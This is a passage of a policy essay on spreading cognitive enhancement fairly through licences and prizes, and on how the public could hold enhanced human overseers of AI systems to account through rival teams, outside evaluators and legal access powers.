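The best-known proposal for spreading new technologies fairly comes from *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, the legal scholar Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane. They argued that the worst injustices arise when people go without an important innovation for a long time, because they may suffer deprivation or fall under the power of those who have it. Their proposed Global Institute for Justice in Innovation would give prizes and grants for inventions that help the worst off, and offer companies longer patents in return for spreading their products more widely. As a last resort, it could license others to make an invention that was spreading too slowly, and compensate the patent holder.

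The proposal suits enhancement in one respect, because it addresses how fast an innovation spreads and so avoids the question of whether to ban or allow it. Licensing could work well for a pill. An institute with the right to issue licences might cut delays like those poorer countries faced with HIV drugs and semaglutide to a year or two. The Medicines Patent Pool already does part of this job, but only with companies that agree to take part.

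A licence gives access only to what a patent covers. It would not train the embryologists and surgeons required for embryo selection and implants. Herasight keeps its genetic score secret, so there may be no patent to license, and a government that developed an enhancement for its own intelligence service would not apply for a patent. The institute would be least able to help with a state programme for a few hundred people, which is the case that concentrates oversight most. It would also need the agreement of the rich countries whose companies own most patents, and those countries have not created it in the 15 years since Buchanan, Cole and Keohane proposed it.

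Prizes might be more useful than licences. An institute could encourage companies to develop methods that spread easily by offering a large reward for an enhancement that a nurse could give or that people could use at home. If it paid in proportion to the number of users in poorer countries, companies would have a reason to seek users there. Even so, the institute could only speed up the spread of an enhancement that worked.

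### Holding enhanced overseers to account

People without special ability often hold experts to account. Juries decide between expert witnesses, parliaments question central bankers, and patients sue surgeons. They can do this without repeating the expert's reasoning, by looking at results, listening to a rival expert, or asking why the expert's story has changed.

In routine work, the public could judge enhanced overseers by their results. If one team approved 1,000 AI systems and 30 of them caused harm that another team had predicted, people without enhancement could see which team was better. But if a single error would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares think is the case, the public would have to judge the team before knowing whether it was right.

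A rival expert may help more. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debates between two AI systems gave people modest help with unfamiliar questions. Two enhanced teams that checked each other's work would help the public in a similar way. The teams would need different employers, preferably governments that don't trust each other, so that neither gained from covering up the other's mistakes. For accountability, the number of independent organisations employing enhanced people may matter more than the number of enhanced people. Fifty people in each of six institutions would be easier to hold to account than 300 in one.

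The size of the ability gap matters too. If enhancement added 3 or even 7 points, the most able unenhanced people could easily follow the enhanced team's work, and existing methods of scrutiny would be enough. If it added 30, perhaps nobody outside the team could tell a sound argument from a clever mistake. Public scrutiny would then depend on evidence that people can check without equal ability, such as a proof that a computer can verify step by step, though alignment may not be provable in that way.

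For now, outsiders lack information more than ability. IFP notes that competition leads companies to keep secret much of what they know about their most advanced models. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and US Senator Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about this the same month (Budd 2026). Cognitive enhancement would not have given senators access to the unpublished assessments.

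The companies are now designing some of the oversight arrangements themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a safety standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents. This would let more independent people judge the company's safety, provided that Anthropic can't choose only friendly evaluators or dismiss those who report something unwelcome.

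Legal powers would make such access more secure. Since August, the European AI Office has been able to require companies to give it information and, where necessary, access to their models. In the United States, nobody has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. A country that gave ordinary evaluators access, the right to publish and the authority to stop a release would spread oversight more widely than today. Without those powers, an enhanced evaluator would understand more of what a company chose to show, but would still need its permission to see the rest.
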